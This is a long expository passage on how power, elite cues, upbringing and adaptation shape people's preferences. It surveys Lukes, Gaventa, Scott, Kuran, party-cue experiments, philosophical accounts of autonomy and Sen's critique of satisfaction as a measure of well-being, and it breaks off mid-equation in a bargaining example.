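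Few cases are that easy. Nelson Polsby, a political scientist on Dahl's side, thought it inappropriate for outsiders to decide what a community should have wanted. Raymond Wolfinger added that if a theory predicts that people will demand something and they don't, either power has stopped them or the theory is wrong, and nobody can tell which. Lukes replied that a thing can exist even if it is hard to prove. He also said that B, not A or the researcher, must judge B's interests, choosing under "conditions of relative autonomy" and independently of A's power. That seems right, but it helps little with the schoolgirl. She has never lived under such conditions, so someone still has to guess what she would choose.

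For evidence of what people would want without elite influence, Lukes recommends watching what they do when the powerful lose some of their control, as Czechoslovakia's communist rulers did in 1968. In quieter times, researchers can watch how people respond to chances to escape a subordinate position. In India, lower castes have repeatedly tried to rise by adopting Brahmin customs such as vegetarianism, and castes treated as untouchable have converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which offered them equality. These efforts count against the common view among outsiders that the caste system rests on genuine agreement about values.

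Lukes takes the conversions as evidence that power had led people to accept a low status, but they may instead show that people never accepted it. A family that converts at the first opportunity could have hated its position for generations and kept quiet. In that case, the upper castes had controlled what the family said and did, but not what it wanted. Upheavals are also poor evidence of what people want when nobody is pressing them. Gramsci's example was the French Revolution, which cost the Church many followers, but people had reasons to hide their faith from the revolutionaries.

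### Gaventa in the Clear Fork Valley

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) is the best-known attempt to find out what people would have wanted without elite influence. Gaventa studied the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area in Kentucky and Tennessee where a British company owned most of the land and residents were very poor despite the great mineral wealth beneath their homes. He wanted to know why they put up with this inequality.

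Miners in the area rebelled in the early 1930s and lost. Gaventa used this history to challenge the common explanation that mountain people stayed quiet because their culture was fatalistic. If culture were the cause, they should have stayed quiet whatever the company and its allies did. He argued that defeats like the miners' teach people not to try again, and that people who expect to lose may protect themselves by no longer wanting what they can't get. They are then more likely to accept powerful people's account of the world, which makes another challenge even less likely. So, in Gaventa's view, winning disputes and controlling the agenda can, over time, shape what people want.

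A comparison between two periods in one valley is much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because other things changed too, such as the price of coal and the strength of the unions. It also has the same weakness as the evidence about caste, since people who rebel when they get the chance may have resented the company throughout. Gaventa's later work makes this more plausible. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2019) argues that commentators who explain the region's support for Donald Trump by its culture overlook widespread resistance there, past and present. Outsiders may think the region is quieter than it is because they have missed some of this resistance.

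### Hidden transcripts and falsified preferences

The political scientist James Scott thought that subordinate people mostly see through the stories that justify their position. He lived for about two years in a rice-growing village in Malaysia, where poor farmers were polite to rich ones in public. In private, the poor farmers mocked the rich ones, and some pilfered from them or worked slowly on purpose. Scott later called what people say in front of the powerful the public transcript, and what they say among themselves the hidden transcript. A researcher who heard only the public transcript would conclude that subordinate people almost everywhere accept their position as just.

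Scott's evidence shows that deference in public is a weak sign of what anyone wants. It doesn't rule out hegemony altogether, because a tenant can make savage jokes about a mean landlord and still take it for granted that there must be landlords.

Timur Kuran, an economist, gave the name preference falsification in 1987 to misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He later used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 took almost everybody by surprise. Here is a version of his model. Ten villagers all privately dislike their headman, and each will say so once enough others have. The numbers they require are

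$$0,\ 2,\ 2,\ 3,\ 4,\ 5,\ 6,\ 7,\ 8,\ 10.$$

The first villager complains whatever the others do. Nobody joins her, because the two next boldest villagers will complain only once two others have, and a visitor would conclude that nine villagers in ten support the headman. Suppose one of those two becomes slightly braver and needs only one person to complain before her. She joins in, which brings in the villager still waiting for two, and so on until nine people are complaining. Only the villager who needs ten keeps quiet. The headman's support appears to have fallen from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, although nobody likes him any less than before.

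The East German regime seems to have made people hide some of their preferences and to have changed others. The demonstrations of 1989 revealed opposition that many people had presumably been hiding. But East Germans, including the regime's opponents, still gave pro-state answers years after the communist government fell. If they had given those answers only out of fear, they should have stopped soon after the fear was gone, whereas preferences people really hold can take decades to change.

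When people falsify their preferences, they can also lead others to hold those preferences sincerely. Kuran argued that when people hide what they think, they deprive everyone else of their knowledge and arguments, until objections that were once dangerous to voice no longer occur to anyone. Suppose the women in the schoolgirl's village regret marrying early but tell their daughters that they are content. The daughters, copying what they see and hear, may grow up sincerely wanting to marry at sixteen.

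### Why a helper needs to know the difference

Suppose the schoolgirl has a falsified preference. She wants to take the scholarship but says she wants to marry because her uncle is listening. Telling her that women can hold office wouldn't help, since she already believes it. She needs to be able to speak without her uncle finding out, and then perhaps money and somewhere safe to live. An adviser who found out what she really wanted and told her family could put her in danger.

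If a woman's wish to marry is an adaptive preference, asking her in private won't change her answer, because she means it. Meeting people who live differently, such as a cousin who went to the capital or a woman who runs the district office, might change what she wants, though she may still want to marry.

A wrong guess has different consequences in the two cases. Someone who mistakes a frightened girl for a deluded one will lecture her on something she knows better than he does. If he mistakes a sincere girl for a frightened one, he will keep waiting for a confession that never comes, and may start to invent one for her.

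Researchers can use a list experiment to find falsified preferences without exposing anybody. For example, they could give half the girls in a district four harmless statements and ask how many are true of them, without asking which. The other half would get the same four statements plus a fifth, "I would rather stay at school than marry." If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.6, about 60 per cent of girls would rather stay at school. If only 20 per cent say so when asked directly, about 40 per cent are hiding it. The method can't identify which girls those are. It also can't detect an adaptive preference, because a girl who has one answers honestly.

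### Experiments on elite cues

Leaders in a democracy have less need to frighten people into agreement, because many voters adopt their leaders' views without being asked. An elite cue is a signal of where a leader or party stands. Researchers can randomly choose which people receive a cue, and the answers of those who don't receive it show what the others would have said without it. Lukes had no such comparison for the cases that interested him most.

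In *Party Over Policy*, Geoffrey Cohen (2003) had 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, all with strong feelings about welfare, read an invented newspaper report about a welfare plan. Some read about a generous plan, which paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and included food stamps, medical insurance and college tuition. Others read about a stringent plan, which paid $250 a month and stopped after eighteen months. The report said either that 95 per cent of House Democrats and 10 per cent of House Republicans backed the plan, or the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 with Democratic support. Within each group, the content of the plan had no direct effect on these ratings.

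Cohen then checked what students would have thought without the cue. The liberals in this comparison each read about one plan, and the conservatives read about both side by side.

| Students | Cue | Generous plan | Stringent plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | None | 4.75 | 3.31 |
| Liberals | Republicans back generous plan, Democrats stringent | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Conservatives | None | 3.00 | 4.71 |
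| Conservatives | Republicans back generous plan, Democrats stringent | 5.00 | 3.57 |

So each group could tell which plan suited its principles, but preferred the other plan once it knew where the parties stood. Conservatives who knew the parties' positions reported reading just as carefully as those who didn't, and remembered about as many details. In the first study, students said that the details of the plan had influenced them a good deal (5.71 out of 7), and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican much less (3.25).

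These were small groups of committed partisans, and the reports also quoted politicians' arguments. Cohen ran another study without the quotations, in which 29 liberals rated the generous plan at 5.20 with no cue and 4.07 after reading that Democrats opposed it. It is less clear that the cues changed what students wanted. In a fourth study, Cohen found that the cues changed what students assumed the policy was like and which moral values they saw in it. A liberal who trusts Democrats not to let children go hungry may take their support for a harsh-looking plan as evidence that it is better than it looks, and still want the same things for poor families as he did before.

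Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, ran a similar experiment with a real politician, Donald Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. They told some people that Trump held the liberal position, others that he held the conservative one, and the rest nothing about him. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him in either direction. So were people who called themselves conservatives, which suggests that some of them use the word to mean loyalty to a party more than what they want for society.

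People in a survey know that someone is studying them. To avoid this, Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, worked with eight Democratic state legislators in the Midwest, who sent real letters to their constituents. Before the letters went out, the researchers asked those constituents for their opinions by telephone, so they could pick issues on which a voter disagreed with the legislator or had no view. The issues included the minimum wage, marijuana and driving licences for undocumented immigrants. The week after the letters arrived, constituents gave their opinions again in a seemingly unrelated survey.

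In the first experiment, one legislator wrote to about half of 1,146 voters, and the researchers managed to interview 395 of the 1,146 again. The letter made people about 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him. In the second, seven legislators sent voters one of three letters at random. One letter took no position, another stated a position with hardly any justification, and the third gave the same position with several sentences of argument. On a scale from 0 (disagree with the legislator) to 1 (agree), the bare statement moved people by 0.039 and the full argument by 0.022. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the difference between the two was not, so the researchers detected no added effect from the arguments. People who had disagreed with the position thought no worse of their legislator for taking it.

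The effects are small, partly because many people never read the letter, but they came from a single letter by a politician most of them had never heard of. The legislators were surprised that the letters worked. Broockman and Butler leave open whether voters defer to anyone in authority or reasonably think that a legislator knows more than they do about pensions. If the voters are right that the legislator knows more, the legislator hasn't exercised power over them in Lukes's sense.

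None of this means that people stop listening to arguments once a leader has spoken. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand used 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. They showed some partisans a message together with a cue from their own leader, Trump or Joe Biden, that contradicted it. The cues often moved people more than the messages did. But the messages worked just as well with an opposing cue as without one. In symbols, if $m$ is the effect of the message and $c$ the effect of the cue, then someone who gets both changes by

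$$m + c + k,$$

where $k$ is whatever the cue does to the message. If an argument moves people 4 points one way and the leader's view moves them 6 points the other way, they should end up 2 points closer to the leader when $k$ is zero. If the cue made them deaf to the argument, they would end up 6 points closer. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found no sign that $k$ differed from zero. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the results and confirmed them.

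Their leaders gave no reasons, though, and in ordinary politics a friendly television channel would supply many. A study described in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) found that clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party, while urging them to think harder made no measurable difference. Cohen's students, by contrast, had the policy details and followed their party anyway. He had chosen students with strong party loyalties, which may explain some of the difference.

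### Lasting preferences or passing opinions

Cohen measured attitudes in the same sitting as the cue, and Broockman and Butler measured them about a week later. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, gave people cues on five issues and asked for their opinions again three days later. About half the effect remained. If the effect kept halving every three days, about a thousandth would be left after a month, but the remaining half could also be something people had learned for good. The Turkish course, by comparison, still had an effect years later.

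These experiments therefore measure opinions about policies. Some of those opinions may last, but they give little direct evidence about what kind of life or society people want. A voter can change her mind about a state pension plan and still want a comfortable old age. She might be less willing to change her mind about something she cares about more. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* examines that possibility and notes that earlier studies left open whether leaders can move their supporters on every issue. But real leaders repeat themselves for years, and an experiment with one letter can't measure the effect of that repetition.

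### Visions of the technological future

Some elites promote a picture of the future as a whole. In 2009, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared visions of social life that nations pursue through science and technology. They compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented it as a danger that a responsible state could contain, while South Korean officials presented it as a means of national development. Jasanoff and Kim traced these visions through policies and political disputes, but they did not measure how far either vision changed what the public wanted.

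An experiment on solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight away from it, comes closer to measuring such an effect. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports that people supported the technology more when the information came from someone in their own party instead of the other one. On a scale from 0 to 10, support was 3.85 instead of 3.48 among Republicans and 5.95 instead of 5.54 among Democrats. These differences are about a fifth as large as the gap between Republicans and Democrats. But the experiment measured only how a messenger affects support for one technology. To measure the effect of a vision of the future, such as those AI companies now publish, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see different visions and ask them months later which future they wanted.

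## When a shaped preference is still a person's own

Parents, textbooks and party leaders all change what people want, and nobody grows up without influences of this kind. A sweeping argument concludes that no preference is ever a person's own:

1. Every preference has causes outside the person's control.
2. A preference with causes outside the person's control is not autonomous.
3. So no preference is autonomous.

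The conclusion would be of little use to anyone advising the schoolgirl. Her wish to marry early would not be her own, but neither would another girl's wish to study or the adviser's wish to help. The conclusion could still be true, so anyone who wants to avoid it has to reject one of the premises.

### Which premise to reject

A few philosophers reject the first premise. Jean-Paul Sartre believed that people choose their own personalities, and Immanuel Kant believed that they freely make themselves good or evil. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, thinks it unwise to require that preferences be uncaused. Anyone who required this would have to deny determinism, the view that past events fix everything that happens. Many causes are also harmless. Nobody thinks worse of a wish to hear more Handel because sound waves and nerve cells help explain it.

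Whether other people helped cause a preference doesn't settle whether it is a person's own. If a friend lends Colburn a CD to get him hooked on Handel, the resulting taste still seems to be his own, while an addiction he acquired without anyone's help does not.

Most philosophers in this debate therefore reject the second premise. They think a preference with outside causes can still be autonomous, but they disagree about what makes it so. Harry Frankfurt thought the person must endorse the preference. John Christman considers how it formed, and Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, considers whether the person could know what explains it. These are procedural accounts, which put no limits on what an autonomous person can want. Natalie Stoljar and Marina Oshana defend substantive accounts, according to which some preferences or social positions are incompatible with autonomy.

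### Strawson on ultimate responsibility

In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Galen Strawson (1994) accepts a conclusion much like that of the sweeping argument, but about responsibility for actions. Someone who acts for a reason does what she does because of how she is mentally. To be truly responsible for the action, she must be responsible for how she is, so she must have chosen to be that way. But she can't make such a choice without some preferences, values or ideals to guide it, which Strawson calls principles of choice $P_1$. To be responsible for having $P_1$, she must have chosen it in the light of earlier principles, $P_2$, and those in the light of $P_3$, and so on. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

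He also gives a more everyday version. Heredity and early experience make people what they are at first, and nobody is responsible for either. A person can change herself later, but what she tries to change and how far she succeeds depend on how heredity and experience have already shaped her. If the schoolgirl marries at sixteen and decides at thirty to become more ambitious, she must already see something good in ambition, and she may have picked up that view from an aunt. If a random event in her brain produced the view instead, she would be no more responsible for it.

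Strawson defines true responsibility as the kind that would make it at least intelligible to punish some people justly with eternal torment in hell and reward others with eternal bliss. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, doubts that such responsibility requires people to have created themselves. He argues that common sense supports this requirement in some cases and contradicts it in others. For example, people readily blame a cruel man even when they know a different childhood would have made him kinder.

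Strawson himself accepts in *The Bounds of Freedom* that people can, in another important sense, be fully responsible for what they do, even though they did not make themselves. An adviser needs no stronger sense of responsibility than this to act on someone's preferences, just as a waiter can bring a diner fish without knowing whether she is the ultimate author of her taste for it. Even if nobody deserves heaven or hell for what they want, a preference could still be a person's own in a way that gives others a reason to act on it.

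### Four cases

The accounts of autonomy give different verdicts on four people whose preferences have outside causes.

The first is the son of the devout mother in Bisin and Verdier's model. He wants a religious life and hopes to raise his children in the faith, and he knows he would probably want neither if he had grown up next door.

In 1973, Thomas Hill described a deferential wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants to see and moves to whichever city suits his career. When she has interests of her own, she counts them as less important than his. Nobody forces her to do any of this. She thinks a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is happy.

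In a case Alfred Mele published in 1995, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has concluded, after years of reflection, that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with copies of Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, wholeheartedly approves of her new values.

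Finally, Colburn describes a cinema that flashes advertisements for ice cream on the screen, each for a single frame, too fast to notice. In the interval, a woman in the audience wants ice cream and supposes that this is because ice cream is nice. Colburn takes the case from a well-known story about a cinema in New Jersey, but the marketing researcher behind the story later admitted that he had faked the evidence.

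### Frankfurt and endorsement

Frankfurt's 1971 account starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wants not to act on that craving, so he can truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. As Scanlon explains, Frankfurt thinks the willing addict lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is one he wants to act on, but still holds him responsible for taking the drug. If Frankfurt is right, people can own desires that they didn't choose and couldn't get rid of, and the devout son's preference is his own as long as he is content to have it.

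Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire gains no special authority from being about another desire. If the son's wish for a religious life needs the backing of a higher desire, that higher desire would seem to need backing too, and so on. Frankfurt had said that a person can end this series by committing himself decisively, which Watson called arbitrary. According to Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". He compared such commitment to checking a sum, where someone who has got the same total twice can reasonably stop because she doesn't expect a third attempt to come out differently. In later work he thought it enough that a person is satisfied with a desire, meaning that she has no interest in changing it. This ends the series because being satisfied doesn't require a further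 desire.

This is a fair answer to the regress, but somebody else may have instilled the endorsement. Marilyn Friedman imagined a woman whose upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wants not to have such disobedient desires. On Frankfurt's account, her reluctance is alien to her. Colburn agrees with Friedman that this seems backwards, and that the woman might be more autonomous if she left the dishes unwashed.

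Friedman's case may depend partly on readers' dislike of the idea that wives should be obedient. A mother might sometimes want to hit her children and wish that she didn't. Her upbringing may have taught her that wish too, but few people would call the urge to hit them her true self. The two examples suggest that neither a desire nor a wish about that desire is automatically the person's own.

Beth is a harder case for Frankfurt. She and Ann now have the same values and the same attitude to those values, so if only present attitudes counted, both women's values would be equally their own. Most people think only Ann's are, but Frankfurt accepted consequences of this kind. He argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether nature or a manipulator arranged them. His position is consistent, but it implies that the dean could make the new values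 Beth's own just by having his brainwashers do a thorough job.

### Christman and personal history

Christman thinks that the difference between Ann and Beth lies in how they came by their values. Colburn lists the conditions that he set out in the early 1990s. A woman is autonomous with respect to a preference if:

- she didn't resist its development while she was aware of it, or would not have resisted if she had been aware;
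- her lack of resistance was not due to anything that limits self-reflection;
- her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception;
- she is minimally rational about the preference now, with no obvious conflicts of desire that significantly affect what she does.

Beth would have fought the brainwashers if she had known about them, so her new values fail the first condition. The devout son's values pass if he went along with his upbringing and could still question it, but they fail if he went along with it because his mother had taught him that doubt was a sin.

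Resistance is an awkward test of whether a preference learned in childhood is a person's own, since many children resist toothbrushing for years and become adults who want clean teeth. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asked instead whether a person would feel alienated from a preference if she reflected on how she came to have it. Feeling alienated means wanting to disown the preference, which is stronger than thinking it could be better.

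The newer test handles the teeth case but has more trouble with Beth's. Beth now reflects with Ann's values, and she could be furious with the dean without wanting her old life back. Christman can answer that the brainwashing has distorted her reflection. Critics will then ask which influences distort reflection and which merely educate it. Suppose the deferential wife learned as a girl that good women don't question their husbands. She feels no alienation, perhaps because of that lesson. But a teacher who urged her to question everything would have influenced her reflection too. Christman seems to need a prior account of autonomous reflection to say which of these influences is a distortion.

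He replies that the person must be capable of feeling otherwise, and that her attitude should survive sustained reflection in a variety of conditions. An observer can look for evidence of this. If the wife has changed her mind about politics, quarrelled with her priest and spent a year living away from her husband, and still wishes to serve him, that is good evidence that the wish is her own. If she has never done anything like this, the observer has to guess how she would feel, as Lukes had to guess what people would want if the powerful left them alone.

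### Colburn and hidden explanations

Colburn thinks a preference is not autonomous if its explanation is necessarily hidden from the person who has it. He calls such influences covert. A preference can still be autonomous if the person merely doesn't know the explanation. Someone might wake up wanting to climb Ben Nevis, a Scottish mountain, because of a photograph he doesn't know he saw a few days earlier. He could find out about the photograph and still want to go.

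The cinema advertisements are different because the woman in the audience can't accept that they are the reason she wants ice cream and go on wanting it in the same way. According to Colburn, one of three things will happen once she learns about them. She may stop wanting ice cream. She may find reasons of her own for wanting it, in which case the advertisements are no longer the correct explanation. Or she may reject the desire but still feel it, so that what seemed an innocent preference is now an unwanted craving.

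The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated one kind of adaptive preference with Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Such preferences also fail the test, because a fox who knew why he thought the grapes were sour would have to admit that they might be delicious. But someone who knowingly adjusts her ambitions to her circumstances hides nothing from herself, and Colburn thinks such planning can even support her autonomy.

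Real advertisements rarely work in complete secrecy, but parts of their influence can be hidden. People who see a commercial before they read the facts about a product may realise that it influenced them directly but not that it also biased how they read the facts. Colburn takes seriously Roger Crisp's suggestion that much persuasive advertising shares the troubling features of the cinema case. If so, many everyday preferences are inauthentic.

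Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that none of this shows anything wrong with the preferences. He suspects that Colburn confuses the causes of a preference with the reasons that justify it, and neglects the difference between what produces a preference and what sustains it. The woman in the cinema may have started wanting ice cream because of the advertisements and kept wanting it because she likes ice cream, and she still has that reason after she learns what the advertisements did.

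One way to answer Bruckner is to count a preference as defective only if the person would repudiate it on learning its cause. He thinks Colburn is sympathetic to this addition. But it brings the test close to Christman's and doesn't resolve Beth's case. She could learn about the brainwashing and carry on working as before, because she would judge what happened by the values the brainwashers gave her. The procedure's influence would clearly be covert only if it also made it impossible for her to know about the brainwashers.

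### Stoljar, Oshana and the charge of disrespect

The deferential wife might pass all these tests. She could approve of her deference, have had every chance to question it, and know that she learned it from her mother. Stoljar argued in 2000 that many feminists would still hesitate to call such a preference autonomous, and that they would be right. In her view, a preference that rests on an oppressive norm of femininity, such as the idea that women exist to serve, can't be autonomous, no matter how it formed.

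Oshana, in work from 1998 onwards, is concerned more with the wife's position than with her preference. Oshana thinks a person governs her own life only if other people don't have the power to govern it for her. The husband has that power, even if he is kind and never uses it against his wife's wishes. Oshana can therefore grant that the wife sincerely wants to serve him and has thought hard about it, while denying that she leads an autonomous life.

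Critics find such views disrespectful. Stoljar seems committed to telling a woman who has thought carefully about her marriage that what she wants from it is not really her own, and the woman, like the schoolgirl with her adviser, would find it hard to argue back. Colburn objects instead that a theorist who first settles which preferences are good, and then defines the rest as inauthentic, has abandoned the purpose of an account of authentic preferences without admitting it. People look for such an account because they want the person's own perspective to help decide what is good for her.

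Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, tries to answer the charge of disrespect by placing requirements on the options a person has instead of on what she ends up preferring. On a view of this kind, the wife's preference could be autonomous if she had been able to earn her own money and leave. If she hadn't, the fault would be in her circumstances, not her judgement.

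This seems better than condemning the preference itself, but it has a drawback. If a woman would choose the household over any career, her preference would be autonomous in a country where women can have careers but might not be in one where they can't, even though her reasons are the same in both.

### The four cases compared

| Account | Devout son | Deferential wife | Beth | Cinema advertisement |
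|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Own, if he is content with it | Own | Own | Own, unless she wishes she didn't want ice cream |
| Christman | Own, if he could question it | Own, if she could question it | Not own on the early test; unclear on the later one | Not own, if learning of the method would make her disown it |
| Colburn | Own, if he can know why he has it | Own, if she can know why she defers | Not own, if she cannot know what the dean did | Not own |
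| Stoljar | Own, unless it rests on an oppressive norm | Not own | No objection on grounds of content | No objection on grounds of content |
| Oshana | He is autonomous if nobody else runs his life | She is not autonomous | Depends on the dean's power over her | No effect on her social position |

The son's case counts against the second premise of the sweeping argument. His mother caused his preference, but none of the five philosophers would reject it for that reason alone. If he has thought about his upbringing, knows how it influenced him, is free to leave the church and still wants a religious life, all five could call the preference his own. They would still disagree about someone who met the same conditions but wanted to be subordinate to another person.

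Beth's case shows why agreement on the son isn't enough. A slow upbringing usually leaves a child with some values from which to criticise the others, while the dean's method left Beth with none of her own. But this is a difference of degree. A sufficiently strict sect could do to a child over fifteen years much of what the brainwashers did to Beth, and the historical accounts don't specify exactly when teaching becomes brainwashing.

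### Does an unflattering origin debunk a preference?

People often mention where a preference came from in order to discredit it. "You only want that because your mother did" can mean that the preference is not your own or that you have no good reason for it, and either can be true without the other. Beth's new values may be excellent, even if they are not hers. A man who misreads an old map and decides, without anyone's help, to settle on an island with no fresh water has a preference that is entirely his own but badly mistaken.

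Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, use an example adapted from Richard Joyce to explain how an origin can undermine a belief. A man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia. He then discovers that somebody gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief could still be true (one species is in fact native to Australia), but he is no longer justified in holding it, because the pill would have worked just as well if it had been false. Let $T$ mean that the belief is true and $B$ that he came to hold it. Then

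$$\frac{P(T \mid B)}{P(\text{not } T \mid B)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(B \mid T)}{P(B \mid \text{not } T)}.$$

With the pill, the last fraction is 1, so his holding the belief is no evidence for it. If he had learned it from a botanist who checks her facts, the fraction would be well above 1, and discovering where the belief came from would make him more confident. The belief has an outside cause in both cases, but its origin undermines it only in the pill case, so debunking by origin is less sweeping than the argument about autonomy.

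Evolutionary debunking arguments replace the pill with natural selection. Their defenders claim that natural selection shaped our values without regard to what is really right or good. Some of these arguments target only particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the tendency to favour our own species. Others, including Joyce's and Sharon Street's, target moral values in general. Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial" and consider the general ones arguably the least plausible. Some critics reject the arguments because similar reasoning would undermine too many other beliefs, and it may be more reasonable to give up the arguments than those beliefs.

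Preferences are harder to debunk in this way, because a preference need not be true or false. The woman who wants ice cream isn't making a claim about the world that the advertisement could have got wrong. But many preferences about the future depend on beliefs. The devout son wants a religious life partly because he believes in God, and his mother would have taught him to believe whether or not God exists. His upbringing is therefore little evidence that God exists, and he should look at what other evidence he has. The same is true of the secular boy next door, whose parents would have taught him their view either way. Both boys may become less confident, but neither has learned anything that favours the other's way of life.

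There is more reason to doubt the wife's belief that women ought to serve their husbands. Husbands benefit when women believe it, so they had a motive to teach it whether or not it was true. This is one good reason to care who gains from a preference, even for someone who thinks the wife's preference is her own.

Debunking arguments usually assume that there are moral truths that evolution could have led people to miss. Some philosophers deny this and think that what is right depends on people's own attitudes. Dale and Saad argue that a belief's origins could matter even if these philosophers are right. Suppose moral facts are whatever people would settle on after reflecting with full information, and a woman believes that wasting food is always wrong. If certain facts about evolution would lead people to abandon that claim on reflection, then evidence of those facts would be evidence against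 her belief. Similarly, if she would drop a preference on learning where it came from, its origin counts against it by her own standards, without anyone having to show that it is false.

Applying their argument to AI, Dale and Saad suggest that designers of a system that combines many people's preferences might exclude those of people whose preferences depend thoroughly on debunked beliefs about who belongs to their group. They also warn that a system could debunk too eagerly. If it learned to reject bias against other species because that bias comes from tribal instincts, it might go on to reject the importance of friends and family on the same grounds. They would rather a system revised its values too little than too much, as long as people can correct it later, because a wrong revision by a powerful system could be catastrophic.

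## Sen's argument that some preferences should not be taken at face value

Suppose Elster's fox can't reach the grapes because somebody has fenced off the vineyard. Utilitarians judge a policy by the happiness or satisfaction it produces. On a simple version of their view, the fence doesn't harm the fox, because he thinks the grapes are sour and doesn't want them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster objected that the fox thinks badly of the grapes only because he can't have them, so his opinion can't justify the fence. Amartya Sen made a similar objection on behalf of poor people, particularly poor women in India, and supported it with evidence about illness and death.

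### Adaptation that nobody notices

Elster reserved the term "adaptive preference" for preferences that change without the person noticing. He contrasted this with character planning, in which someone sets out to change their own desires, as the Stoics recommended. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey, 2010) reports that Elster accepted that people who change their desires deliberately can remain autonomous, but thought very few adaptive preferences form that way.

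Elster suggested some signs that a person's preferences have adapted without her noticing. Such people criticize what they can't have, whereas a character planner learns to appreciate what she does have. They also tend to overdo the criticism, and they change their minds quickly once the thing becomes available. Breakey thinks they change so quickly because they never stopped wanting it. They have fallen into a habit of dwelling on its faults, which they drop as soon as they can have it. For example, a man who complains that his boss's job is nothing but meetings may accept it within an hour of being offered it.

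If the schoolgirl would stop wanting to marry as soon as she was offered a scholarship, her preference for marriage might well have been adaptive in Elster's sense. A woman who prefers the village after living in both the village and the capital will probably keep that preference wherever she is, because she knows what both are like. But a falsified preference can disappear as quickly as an adaptive one, so a quick reversal doesn't show which kind the schoolgirl had.

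### From small desires to a misleading measure

Sen's argument in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) runs roughly as follows:

1. People who have been deprived for a long time often cut their desires down to what seems feasible.
2. A measure of satisfaction compares what people get with what they desire.
3. So deprived people who have cut down their desires can look as well off as people who have much more.
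4. But hunger, illness and overwork are bad for them, however satisfied they are.
5. So satisfaction is not an adequate measure of well-being.

Here is a simple model, with invented numbers. Suppose a woman needs $n$ calories a day and gets $a$. Her desire $d$ lies somewhere between the two, depending on how far she has adapted, and her satisfaction $s$ is what she gets divided by what she desires:

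$$d = (1-t)\,n + t\,a, \qquad s = \frac{a}{d}.$$

Suppose a woman has stopped desiring a fraction $t$ of the food she needs but doesn't get. If $t = 0$, she still desires all she needs, and if $t = 1$, she desires only what she gets. Now suppose two women each need 2,000 calories. One gets 1,000 and has adapted almost completely ($t = 0.9$), so she desires 1,100 and is 91 per cent satisfied. The other gets 1,600 but has adapted only a little ($t = 0.2$), so she desires 1,920 and is 83 per cent satisfied. A government that sent food to the less satisfied woman would send it to the one who already had more.

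According to Sen, deprived people might want less because they are used to inequality, know of no alternative, have lost hope, or think the established order is legitimate. He says that lowering their desires to match their prospects makes good sense, because it can save them from serious disappointment.

Utilitarians are most likely to resist Sen's claim that hunger is bad for someone however satisfied she is. Those who think well-being consists in getting what one desires can reply that Sen has assumed they are wrong. They can add that hunger will frustrate the woman's other desires, such as her wish to see her children grow up, so a complete account of her desires would show most of the harm. Sen answers that illness and undernourishment are bad for people even if they have never thought about their own welfare. Most readers will probably agree, but Sen is appealing to their judgement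 rather than deriving the claim from anything more basic.

### Why the deprived may not complain

Some writers concluded that the idea of personal welfare didn't fit traditional Indian society. They observed that a typical rural woman would find a question about her own welfare unintelligible, or would answer it by describing how her family was doing. Sen replied that such attitudes vary within India and can change quickly when women take paid work or enter politics. He also thought these attitudes help inequality persist, because a woman who never asks what she gets out of the household is unlikely to demand more.

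Sen used the mathematician John Nash's model of bargaining to explain how this might work. In the model, two people both gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the proceeds. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would have without an agreement. Sen suggested replacing each person's actual well-being with what that person perceives as their interest.

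Suppose a couple have twelve loaves to divide, and would have none if they fell out. If each cares only about their own share, the product is largest when they get six loaves each. Now suppose the wife has learned to count each loaf her husband eats as worth a quarter of a loaf to her, while he counts only his own. With $h$ loaves for him and $w$ for her, they maximise

$$h\left(w + \tfrac{1}{4}h\right), \qquad h + w = 12,$$

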